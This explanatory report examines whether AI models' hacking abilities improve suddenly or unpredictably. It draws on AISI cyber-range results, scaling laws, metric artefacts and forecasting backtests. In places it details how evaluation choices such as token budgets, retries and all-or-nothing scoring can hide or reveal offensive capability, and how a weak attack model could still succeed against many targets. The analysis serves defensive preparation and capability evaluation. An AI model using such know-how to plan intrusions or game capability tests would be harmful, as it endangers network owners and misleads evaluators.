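# Are gains in AI hacking ability sudden and unpredictable, and what does that mean for preparing defences?

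## What it means to call a hacking ability emergent

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers now connect these models to tools, which lets them write software, run commands and work through long tasks alone. The same skills let them break into computer systems. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tracked this hacking ability since 2023. Around April 2024, the best models could barely finish beginners' exercises, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. People who build, test and regulate AI often call the ability "emergent", a word with a long history in physics and biology and several meanings in AI.

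In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon afterwards, performed well above both trend lines. At the start of December AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two newer OpenAI models had solved the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The network had taken five months to design, build and secure. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) quotes the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The testers were therefore surprised even though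 they had trend lines, and it is not obvious whether the ability itself is unpredictable or the lines were poor.

### Three claims in one word

Part of the trouble is that researchers use "emergent" in at least four distinct ways, as Rogers and Luccioni (2023) found in *Position*, a critique of loose claims about language models. Three claims matter for hacking ability.

A **sudden gain** occurs when a score stays near zero over many models and then rises steeply with a small further improvement. The phrase "step change" suggests this kind of gain, as in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). An **unforeseen gain** is one that earlier forecasts or trend lines did not predict, and de Zoete's remark is about this kind. An **untargeted gain** is a gain in a skill that developers did not train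 for directly and that came with general improvement. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* attributes to AISI the view that hacking skill increasingly arrives as a by-product of progress in autonomy and programming.

A gain can be sudden, unpredicted or unintended without being either of the other two. Suppose a developer trains each new model on security puzzles and correctly predicts from pilot experiments that scores will stay at zero for seven models and jump with the eighth. That gain is sudden, but the developer intended and predicted it. Now suppose another developer trains its models directly on finding flaws in websites, and the score rises five points with each model when analysts had forecast two. That gain is unpredicted, but it is gradual and intended. Finally, suppose a firm trains its models only to write accounting software, and their score at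 spotting security flaws rises three points per model, as an analyst had forecast a year earlier. That gain is unintended, but it is gradual and predicted.

These differences matter in practice. If gains are untargeted, a developer cannot keep hacking ability out of a model just by leaving hacking out of its training. If gains are sudden, a model can cross a danger threshold between safety tests. A defender may care less about whether gains are sudden, because a steady rise that nobody forecast leaves as little time to prepare as a jump does.

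### How developers make a model, and what they can predict

Training has two main stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. After each guess, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right answer more likely. The text typically includes program code, as Rogers and Luccioni note. Even a model with no dedicated security training has therefore very probably been trained on a good deal of text about how software works and fails, so "not trained for" is an imprecise description of its hacking ability.

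The second stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts a task, an automatic check confirms success or failure, and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. Programming and hacking both suit this method because a computer can test whether code works or whether an attempt broke into a system. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), treats the resulting models as a separate class because they differ enough from earlier ones. The training runs can be large. OpenAI paused one in 2026 while it tightened the security of its training systems, and restarted it on August 28th.

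Prediction works best for the first stage, where error has an exact meaning. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its error on that token is −ln *p*, which is about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.11 when *p* is 0.9. The average over a large body of text is the model's loss. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this average error to the model's computing power, data and size. In its simplest form it reads

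*L* = *a* · *C*^(−*b*)

where *L* is the loss, *C* the computing power spent on training, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from models they have already trained. On logarithmic axes the formula is a straight line. With *b* at 0.05, to take a round value for illustration, ten times the computing power lowers the loss by about 11 percent.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compared the three quantities to ingredients in a chemical reaction, because a shortage of any one limits the result. They also explained that companies like such laws because a developer can calculate what a given improvement in loss will cost before paying for it, and lower loss tends to go with better average performance across many tasks.

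### How the idea of emergent abilities developed

Ganguli and colleagues mainly argued that a developer can predict a model's loss, which is an average, and still not know which particular things the model will be able to do. Their clearest example is three-digit addition by GPT-3, a family of OpenAI models from 2020. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of the sums right, while the version with 13 billion got 8 percent and the one with 175 billion got 80 percent. Gopher, a DeepMind model, showed a similar pattern on a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing earns 25 percent. Versions below 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent, and the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60 percent. A case closer to hacking is a Google model that writes programs. When Google roughly doubled its size from 68 to 138 billion parameters, the share of programs that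 solved a set problem rose from 6 to 13 percent. The previous hundredfold increase in size had brought only very small gains.

A model's average loss can fall smoothly while its ability at one task jumps, because any single task is a tiny part of everything the model predicts. If one sentence in a million is a sum, a model could go from getting every sum wrong to getting every sum right and its loss would hardly change. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than the average of a season. But their examples are weaker evidence of sudden gains than they look. Between 13 and 175 billion parameters a model grows more than thirteenfold, and three points on a graph cannot show whether the skill arrived all at once or gradually.

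Berti and colleagues trace the word "emergent" to the writer George Henry Lewes in 1877. The physicist Philip Anderson made the concept famous in his 1972 essay "More Is Different", where he argued that entirely new properties appear at each level of complexity. John Hopfield applied the idea to networks of artificial neurons in 1982.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gave the term its present meaning for language models, in which an ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. Wei, Tay and colleagues plotted test scores against training compute, counted in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations), and looked for curves that stay near random guessing up to some threshold and then climb well above it. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of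 compute. The score then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, in the model with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models showed the same sharp rise at about 10²³ FLOPs and 68 billion parameters.

Wei and colleagues make all three claims in this paper. Their curves are evidence that the gains are sudden. They also call the abilities unpredictable and say that pre-training did not explicitly include the tasks. The step from sudden to unpredictable is somewhat doubtful. They write that the abilities are absent in small models and "thus" impossible to predict by extrapolating the small models' performance, but that follows only if a forecaster has nothing except the score that stays at zero. A forecaster who tracks another measure that does change in small models might do better. Wei and colleagues themselves found that the loss on six such tasks was already improving while the headline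 scores were flat.

Their best example of a real surprise is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed it at every size. Its makers wrongly suspected that the model's design was to blame and suggested building a different kind. Google's PaLM later passed the test with much the same design, because it was trained with about eight times as much compute as the largest version of GPT-3.

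The threshold for an ability also varies between models. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat random guessing while LaMDA and GPT-3 models more than twice its size did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data. The survey also focuses on pre-trained models, whereas current hacking models have gone through heavy reinforcement learning as well. The 2022 curves are therefore a precedent for current models but don't measure how their abilities develop.

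The definition spread anyway. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences, reports more than 5,500 citations of the paper. The textbook-style survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the definition and includes the objection that many of the jumps result from how researchers score the tests.

Complexity scientists, who study systems of many interacting parts, use the word more strictly. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) call a property emergent when a system becomes organised so that a new, simpler description is enough to predict its behaviour. In fluid dynamics, for example, an engineer can predict how water flows from its mass and pressure without following individual molecules. The change need not be abrupt. They list five conditions, of which at least some should hold: a new organisation that appears as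 the system grows, a rapid transition, compressed representations inside the system, a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities, and skills that carry over from one task to different ones. On their account, a program that starts working only when somebody adds the last missing piece is not emergent just because it improves abruptly. Hacking scores alone therefore cannot show whether an ability meets this standard, and somebody would have to look inside the network. Berti and colleagues adopt the stricter test and observe that most of the 137 abilities in Wei's catalogue have not yet been checked against it. The standard is scientifically sound but of limited use to defenders, who need to know when a model will be able to do something and how much warning they will have.

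### How testers measure hacking ability

Breaking into software takes two skills: finding a vulnerability, which is a flaw in the software, and building an exploit, which is a working method of using that flaw. Finding a vulnerability can mean, for instance, reading code for a line that could corrupt the computer's memory. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, treats the two skills separately. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber tests and found that most of them measure exploit-building. It knew of no test for finding flaws in source code that wasn't already saturated, meaning that the best models score too near the maximum for the test to separate them. Evidence for a reported leap in "hacking" may therefore cover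 only exploit-building.

The simplest test is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained security puzzle that the model solves by retrieving a hidden string. AISI sorts its puzzles into four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". It also has a set of self-contained tasks, each with an estimate of how long it would take a human expert. AISI timed real people on more than a third of these tasks and uses experts' guesses for the rest. It then uses the model's successes and failures to calculate a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. For example, AISI estimates that the older Anthropic model Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The doubling time is the number of months the horizon takes to double.

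These figures depend on the resources the tester gives the model. AISI caps the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write during an attempt, at 2.5 million tokens per task so that old and new models are comparable. It acknowledges that this understates what the newest models can do. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through a larger budget, better tools, prompts or extra training. A score can rise because of better elicitation as well as a better model.

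A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model must carry out a whole multi-step attack. One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Testers can count the attempts that reach the end or the average number of steps completed, and the same model may look quite different depending on which they use. The range is easier than a real target in some respects because, as AISI points out, it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy, the range that the two newer OpenAI models solved, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, although AISI ran that test with the models' safeguards against misuse switched off.

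### What would count as evidence

To establish that a gain is sudden, a tester needs many models that differ only slightly in general ability, and a score that gives credit for partial progress. The gain is sudden if the number of finished attacks and the average number of steps completed both stay near zero and then rise sharply together, but not if the steps had been rising slowly for a year while no attacks were finished. Release dates are a poor basis for this comparison, because a developer that skips several model sizes at once will produce a jump regardless of when it releases the models.

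Showing that a gain was unforeseen requires a dated forecast with a stated range, and a result outside that range. Results above a trend line are weaker evidence. AISI says that its own fitted curve "is not a future prediction, nor a fixed law", so a model that beats the curve shows that the pace changed, but a careful forecaster might still have allowed for it. Expressions of surprise are weaker still, because nobody can check afterwards what odds the speaker would have given. Evidence against the claim that a gain was unforeseen would include a published forecast whose range contained the result, or a method that can predict the result using only data from earlier models.

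The clearest test of whether a gain in hacking ability was untargeted would be to compare two models that differ only in whether their reinforcement learning included security tasks. If both improved equally at hacking, the gain came from general skill. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison because, as Krakauer and colleagues point out, the training data are typically unknown, so they have to rely on indirect evidence. Hacking scores that rise in step with ordinary programming scores suggest that the gain was untargeted. A developer's admission that it trained on security tasks is evidence against this, as is a hacking score that rises sharply while programming scores stay flat.

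## How scoring can make steady progress look sudden

Most hacking tests give a model full marks or none, depending on whether it completes the whole task, such as retrieving a hidden string or taking over a network. A model can therefore get steadily better at every part of a task while its score stays at zero. The score then climbs steeply once the model is reliable enough at each part to complete them all in sequence. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps researchers had seen in language models came from the metric, the rule that turns answers into a score, while the models' errors became smoothly rarer as the models grew.

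### How a metric can produce a jump

Arithmetic is the simplest case. Suppose the answer to a sum has *L* digits and the model gets each digit right with probability *p*. If the digits are independent of one another, the chance that the whole answer is right is

*p*^*L*

while the average number of wrong digits is

*L* × (1 − *p*)

With five digits, raising *p*, the chance of getting each digit right, from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the average number of wrong digits linearly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. The share of perfect answers, *p*⁵, goes from 3 percent to 17 percent to 59 percent. Scaling laws describe a loss that falls smoothly as models grow, and because the loss on a token is −ln *p*, *p* rises smoothly too. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that digits are not independent and treat the formula *p*⁵ as an approximation.

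They tested it on four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, with two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they gave credit only for perfect answers, the familiar jump appeared on answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, the improvement with size was smooth. With many more test questions, even the smallest model got more perfect answers than chance would give, and the share of perfect answers fell with the length of the answer roughly as *p*^*L* predicts.

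Schaeffer and colleagues tested how widely this applied using BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Among the BIG-Bench cases in Wei's catalogue of emergent abilities, more than 92 percent appeared under just two metrics. One gives credit only if the output exactly matches the target text, and the other, used for multiple-choice questions, only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. The 92 percent would mean little if nearly every task used those two metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues partly address this by noting that BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, and that the jumps don't appear under the other metrics. They also warn that with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten families of models, there are some 88,000 combinations, a few of which will probably show a jump by chance.

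Steady progress can also look sudden on multiple-choice tasks, which don't need many steps. If a model's probability for the right one of two options rises from 0.49 to 0.51, its mark on that question goes from zero to one. The Brier score for two options is the squared gap between 1 and the probability on the right answer, so it only falls from 0.26 to 0.24. When Schaeffer and colleagues re-scored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, the jumps on those tasks disappeared.

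They also deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct pictures, and the average error fell smoothly as size increased. When they instead counted only the pictures whose error was below a suitable fixed cut-off, the ability to reconstruct pictures seemed to appear suddenly as size increased. They got a similar curve for handwritten character recognition by giving credit only when a network classified several characters in a row correctly.

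These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but they don't prove that metrics created all of them. Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't rule out real emergent abilities. Some jumps remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found the same tipping point on two broad exams with the Brier score as with accuracy. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which models learned facts from invented biographies, and the sharp transition appeared even in the loss.

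The smoother metric is not always the more accurate one. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had language models forecast quantities in simulated strategy games and scored the same forecasts in two ways. More capable models did better on yes-or-no questions about a single cut-off, but worse on long-range forecasts when the score covered the whole range of possible outcomes, because they were too confident that growth would continue. Testers therefore have to choose a metric based on how the result will be used.

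### The arithmetic of a 32-step attack

The same formula applies to hacking. Suppose an attack has *n* steps, the model succeeds at each with probability *p*, one failure ends the attempt, and success at one step has no effect on the chance at the next. The model completes the first two steps with probability *p* × *p*, the first three with probability *p*³, and the whole attack with probability

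*p*^*n*

Since the chance of completing at least *k* steps is *p*^*k*, the average number of steps completed is the sum *p* + *p*² + … + *p*^*n*, which equals

*p*(1 − *p*^*n*) / (1 − *p*)

For an attack of 32 steps, the length of AISI's range The Last Ones, the two formulas give these figures:

| Chance of success per step | Runs finished | Average steps completed | Chance that ten runs include no finish |
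|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.1% | 4.0 | 99% |
| 0.90 | 3% | 8.7 | 71% |
| 0.95 | 19% | 15.3 | 12% |
| 0.98 | 52% | 23.3 | under 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 72% | 27.2 | under 0.1% |

When the model improves from 0.80 to 0.90, it gets more than twice as far, but a tester who counts only finished runs will most likely record zero both times. A gain of three points, from 0.95 to 0.98, raises the completion rate from 19 to 52 percent.

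*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to show how many steps a model can complete at a given overall success rate *s*, which is ln *s* / ln *p*. At an overall success rate of 50 percent, a model with a success rate per step of *p* = 0.98 can complete about 34 steps, one with 0.99 about 69, and one with 0.995 about 138. Each time the failure rate per step halves, the length of the task roughly doubles. A developer who looked only at accuracy on single steps would see progress slow over that range, while the length of attack the model could complete grew exponentially.

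The formula also limits how fast a score can climb. Halving the failure rate per step turns a completion rate into its square root, so successive halvings raise it from 10 percent to 32, 56, 75 and 87. If the failure rate halves every 4.7 months, in line with AISI's February estimate for the doubling of task length, that climb takes about 19 months. For a longer attack, the climb starts later but takes just as long. Multiplication alone can therefore make steady progress look steep, but it can't produce an overnight change. On Zero Energy, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra, less than a year newer, succeeded in every completed run. Even allowing for the small numbers of runs, that is faster than a chain of equally hard steps would give at the February pace, so either the pace had picked up or the task was not such a chain.

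### Checking the formula against a real result

When AISI first tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, the model finished 3 of 10 runs. If the model has the same chance *p* of completing each of the 32 steps, a 30 percent finish rate implies that *p* is about 0.963 and that the model should complete about 18 steps on average. AISI reported an average of 22.

The mismatch is too small to refute the formula. An average of 22 steps implies a *p* of about 0.976 and a completion rate of 46 percent, and a model with that rate would finish three or fewer runs out of ten about a quarter of the time. But a different explanation fits the same numbers just as well. If the model never failed at 31 of the 32 steps but got past the nineteenth only 30 percent of the time, it would finish 30 percent of its runs and complete 22.2 steps on average.

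These accounts differ in how much warning we would get before a jump. If the steps are equally hard, small gains in reliability on each step raise the completion rate, and the average number of steps completed gives warning. If one step is the obstacle, a single new skill could take the completion rate from zero to nearly 100 percent. Until then, the average would stay at 18 steps, however close the model was to acquiring the skill. Real ranges probably lie in between. On Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, Mythos Preview got stuck in the sections about ordinary office computing, so difficulty is clearly uneven.

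The evidence from The Last Ones points away from a sudden gain in the strict sense. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in that test, finished no runs, so a count of finished runs shows the ability going from absent to present. But the older model already completed 16 steps on average, which is halfway through the attack. The rise from 16 to 22 steps is still large, because under the simple formula it means halving the failure rate per step.

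Agents can also retry failed steps, which the formula leaves out. A model that succeeds on 60 percent of single tries would finish a 32-step attack about once in 12 million runs if it had one try per step. With four tries per step, and if a failed try does no harm, it would get through each step 97.4 percent of the time and finish 44 percent of its runs. AISI's range allows retries because it doesn't penalise setting off alarms. A defended network might shut out an attacker after the first clumsy attempt, so the same model could have a much lower *p* there.

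The token budget largely determines how many tries a model gets. In the AISI study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones and up to 50 million on each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks. Scores rose substantially with the budget. Letting a model submit answers repeatedly also helped in all their other tests, which covered mathematics, medicine and programming. The value of *p* therefore depends on the budget and the network as well as the model.

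Errors within a run also tend to cluster. Sinha and colleagues gave models the deliberately easy task of looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total, and told them exactly what to look up at each turn. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing fifteen turns without an error. The models also became less accurate per turn as they went on. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more new ones, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem. GPT-5, the best of those tested in 2025, carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

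Researchers disagree about whether failure becomes more or less likely as a task goes on. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) examined data from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. It found that a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human fitted the results about as well as METR's more complicated curve. This is the chain formula in continuous form, and it means that doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord abandoned the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton found that a declining risk of failure fitted the data better for every model. If the risk does decline, the simple formula would underestimate the chance that very long attacks succeed.

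Ord's new conclusion may not hold either. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern even if the risk of failure within each task is constant or rising. Suppose a model has a 0.9 probability of getting through each hour without failing on half of all tasks, and a 0.5 probability on the other half. It finishes 70 percent of one-hour tasks. If it got through every hour at that same rate, it would finish 24 percent of four-hour tasks, but it finishes 36 percent because nearly all its successes on the longer tasks come from the easy half.

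Zhao also ran an experiment that shows why it is risky to apply a *p* measured on short tasks to long ones. An open-weight model worked through chains of simple arithmetic in which each result fed the next. When the task was 24 steps long, the model got every step right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step task, it got them all right in only 573. Much of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. Zhao found this effect by checking the model's work at a fixed point along the way, and it would usually be missed by a score recorded only at the end of a task. A tester who measured *p* on short security puzzles and raised it to the 32nd power could get an estimate that is much too high, because steps get harder in a long task, or much too low, because the model can retry.

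### Tests that are too hard, and too few models

A test can also hide early progress if it is too hard for the number of attempts, which researchers call a floor effect. With ten runs, the lowest score above zero is 10 percent. A model that finishes 3 percent of its runs will usually score zero, and a tester would need 99 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it finish at least once. Schaeffer and colleagues could easily generate extra sums, but 99 runs on a cyber range at 100 million tokens each would take 9.9 billion tokens.

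A tight token budget lowers the scores further. McFadyen and colleagues compare it to testing a human expert under severe time pressure, and they found that newer models usually gain more from a large budget than older ones do. Models tested on a fixed low budget can therefore fail in similar ways while the gap in their abilities grows. If the tester then raises the budget, several years of unnoticed improvement may appear in one result.

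One remedy is to give credit for partial progress, as AISI does when it counts steps on The Last Ones. *ExploitBench* (2026) tests exploit-building by giving a model a known vulnerability in a large, well-defended piece of software and recording which of 16 stages it completes, from reaching the relevant code to full control. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) adds checkpoints to capture-the-flag tasks because agents often get a foothold without finishing.

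Partial credit can also distort results. Adding up checkpoints treats them as equal, even though one may be far harder than all the rest. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* takes its checkpoints from published solutions to puzzles that each have a single route. Checkpoints would be much harder to write for a network like Zero Energy, where AISI planted no route.

Even a perfect metric cannot distinguish a sudden jump from a steep but steady rise if there are too few models in between. The two largest GPT-3 versions that Schaeffer and colleagues could use had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap. Hacking tests have the same problem. McFadyen and colleagues compare only five models on The Last Ones. AISI's estimates of long time horizons rest on six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so these tasks could not measure the upper limit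 of its ability. AISI therefore says it is unclear whether the newest models were a one-off break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

Testing intermediate versions of a model can help show how its abilities progressed. A later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one. Under the chain formula, *p* has to rise only from about 0.963 to 0.984 to produce that doubling.

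### Why the all-or-nothing score may still be the one that matters

The steep curve is still real. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a blog post on the dispute, compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump rises steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost zero to almost certain over a small part of that progress. If the goal is to get over the hurdle, the chance of clearing it is the relevant measure. An attacker who wants control of a network needs every step of the attack to work, so defenders have reason to care about the completion rate even if the underlying skills improved smoothly.

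This reply is right about the final goal but slightly overstates how all-or-nothing an attack is. An intruder who gets halfway may already be able to steal data, and a human can take over where the model gets stuck. Attackers can also try many targets. A model that finishes 3 percent of its attempts would probably look harmless in a ten-run test, but against 100 similar networks it would get into at least one about 95 percent of the time, if the attempts are independent and failures carry no penalty. A criminal who doesn't mind which company is the victim can therefore do damage with a model whose completion rate is well below the level at which a tester would call the range solved.

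The other reply is that a smooth underlying curve gives warning only to someone who measures it beforehand and knows what level is enough. The average number of steps completed doesn't establish that level. If every step is equally likely to succeed, a model that averages 16 of 32 steps would already finish about a fifth of its runs, but a model that cannot do the last step could average 31 and never finish. Windows on Theory adds that people may not know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts before anyone has solved it. Schaeffer and colleagues studied sums, where it is easy to tell how close a wrong answer is to the right one. By contrast, in a network with no planted way in, a tester may not be able to list the steps until somebody has broken in.

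## Experiments on predicting an ability before it appears

Since 2023, researchers have tested whether they can predict what later models will be able to do from the results of small or early ones. Most use backtests, in which they set aside the scores of the strongest models, fit a formula to the scores of the weaker ones, and compare its predictions with the scores they set aside. They usually measure how far ahead a forecast reaches by training compute. A forecast that reaches 1,000 times ahead is based on models that used at most a thousandth of the compute of the model it predicts. Forecasts have reached much further ahead when the weaker models already succeeded some of the time than when they always failed.

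### Extrapolating a score that has started to rise

The earliest of these forecasts also extrapolated the furthest. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two predictions that the company made before GPT-4 had finished training. One was of GPT-4's loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. OpenAI took the usual scaling law, added a constant for the error that remains however much compute a developer uses, and fitted it to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The predicted loss was very close to the actual one.

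The other prediction was for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. This time the smaller models had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the formula was

average of −ln(pass rate) = *α* · *C*^(−*k*)

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem. If *k* were 0.1, a thousandfold increase in compute would halve the left side, and a pass rate of 2 percent would become 14 percent. The logarithm helps because it undoes the arithmetic of chains: −ln(*p*^*n*) is just *n* times −ln *p*, so it falls as smoothly as the loss on a single part.

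Zero has no logarithm, though, so the formula works only for problems that the smaller models solve at least occasionally. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six levels of difficulty. The predictions were accurate except at the easiest level, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. This is good evidence that a developer can predict growing reliability at tasks its models sometimes manage. The results don't cover the 15 hardest problems, where a new ability would have shown up.

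Later forecasts with public models worked over a smaller range of compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports a backtest on Pythia, a family of open-weight models with up to 12 billion parameters. Forecasts of the largest model's pass rate were useful if they drew on models trained with at least about a hundredth of its compute. When they used only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. OpenAI may have done better partly because it had built its training system to behave predictably at every size.

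### Abilities that weaker models don't show at all

For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, researchers at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University trained more than 30 models on the same mix of English and Chinese text. The models had 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and the researchers gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were two broad exams and two sets of school mathematics problems, every model stayed at chance level until its loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

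Such a threshold would help developers, who can calculate a model's loss in advance. But nobody could have found the 2.2 threshold from models that had not reached it, because their scores did not show how close they were. It also applies only to models that are trained on the same text and split it into tokens in the same way.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a partial solution. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task. When they fine-tuned models that had scored at chance, some began to succeed, and the more examples they used, the weaker the models that could do so. If *E* is the loss at which scores start to rise and *D* is the number of examples, they found that

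*E* = *u* · (log *D*)^*v* + *w*

fitted well, with *u*, *v* and *w* as constants. They then set *D* to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the loss at which a model would manage the task without fine-tuning.

The researchers tested this on four tasks. They fitted the formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model, which scored at or near chance, and predicted when versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters would start to improve. All four predictions were within 0.1 of the loss at which improvement began. The method could predict up to 4.3 times ahead in compute on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and 3.9 times on school mathematics, but only 2.3 times on judging grammar and 1.9 times on common-sense questions. Even a fourfold lead would not have covered the eightfold increase in compute from GPT-3 to PaLM.

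Snell and colleagues also tried a case closer to hacking, a hard programming test called APPS. Even the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 solved only 0.16 percent of the problems. They predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this, because Meta released no Llama 2 model of that size. They warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

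### Predicting one test from others

A model that fails one test completely may still be improving on others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 open models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Three scores that combined these results accounted for about 97 percent of the variation between models, and a single measure of general ability accounted for nearly 80 percent. They used the three scores to predict results on other tests, with an S-shaped curve that starts flat, steepens and levels off near the maximum.

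Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to the 47 models that had used no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, and checked them on the other 30, including a Llama 2 ten times as large. The curves accurately predicted where models would start to succeed at four tasks from Wei's catalogue of emergent abilities, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. For the arithmetic, they fitted the curves to even weaker models. Predictions from compute alone were much less accurate. They published the fitted curves in May 2024, and the predictions also held for 20 newer models they collected by September.

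Ruan and colleagues also applied the method to AgentBench and AgentBoard, collections of tasks in which a model has to act over many rounds. From clearly weaker models, they predicted GPT-4's score on both and Claude 2's on AgentBench, with programming skill carrying a lot of weight in the formula. Two models is a very small sample. The method also requires the stronger model's scores on standard tests. A developer can therefore use it to estimate the result of an expensive agent test from cheaper standard ones, but to predict how a model that doesn't exist yet would do, the developer would first have to predict its standard test scores.

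Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a similar approach with 179 models and 38 tests. They gave each model one number for its ability and each test one for its difficulty:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* = slope × (ability − difficulty)

A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. When *x* is −4 the score is 1.8 percent, and when it is −6 the score is 0.2 percent. A tester with ten attempts would most likely record no successes in either case, so the results can't show how far away success is. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models do well on them yet. If so, a forecaster who relied on those estimates would predict success later than it comes, which for a hacking test is more dangerous than predicting it too early.

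### Scores that follow no simple curve

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed in 2023 that smoother metrics make many jumps disappear. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) found that a smooth metric can still be hard to predict. The researchers tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice tests and followed each question through the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a mark. On a test of school science, the probability of the right answer, out of everything the model could have written, rose closely in line with compute for about 90 percent of the questions. When they compared the right answer only with the other options, the share fell to 40 percent. It hardly changed when they used the Brier score, and fell further when they marked answers simply right or wrong.

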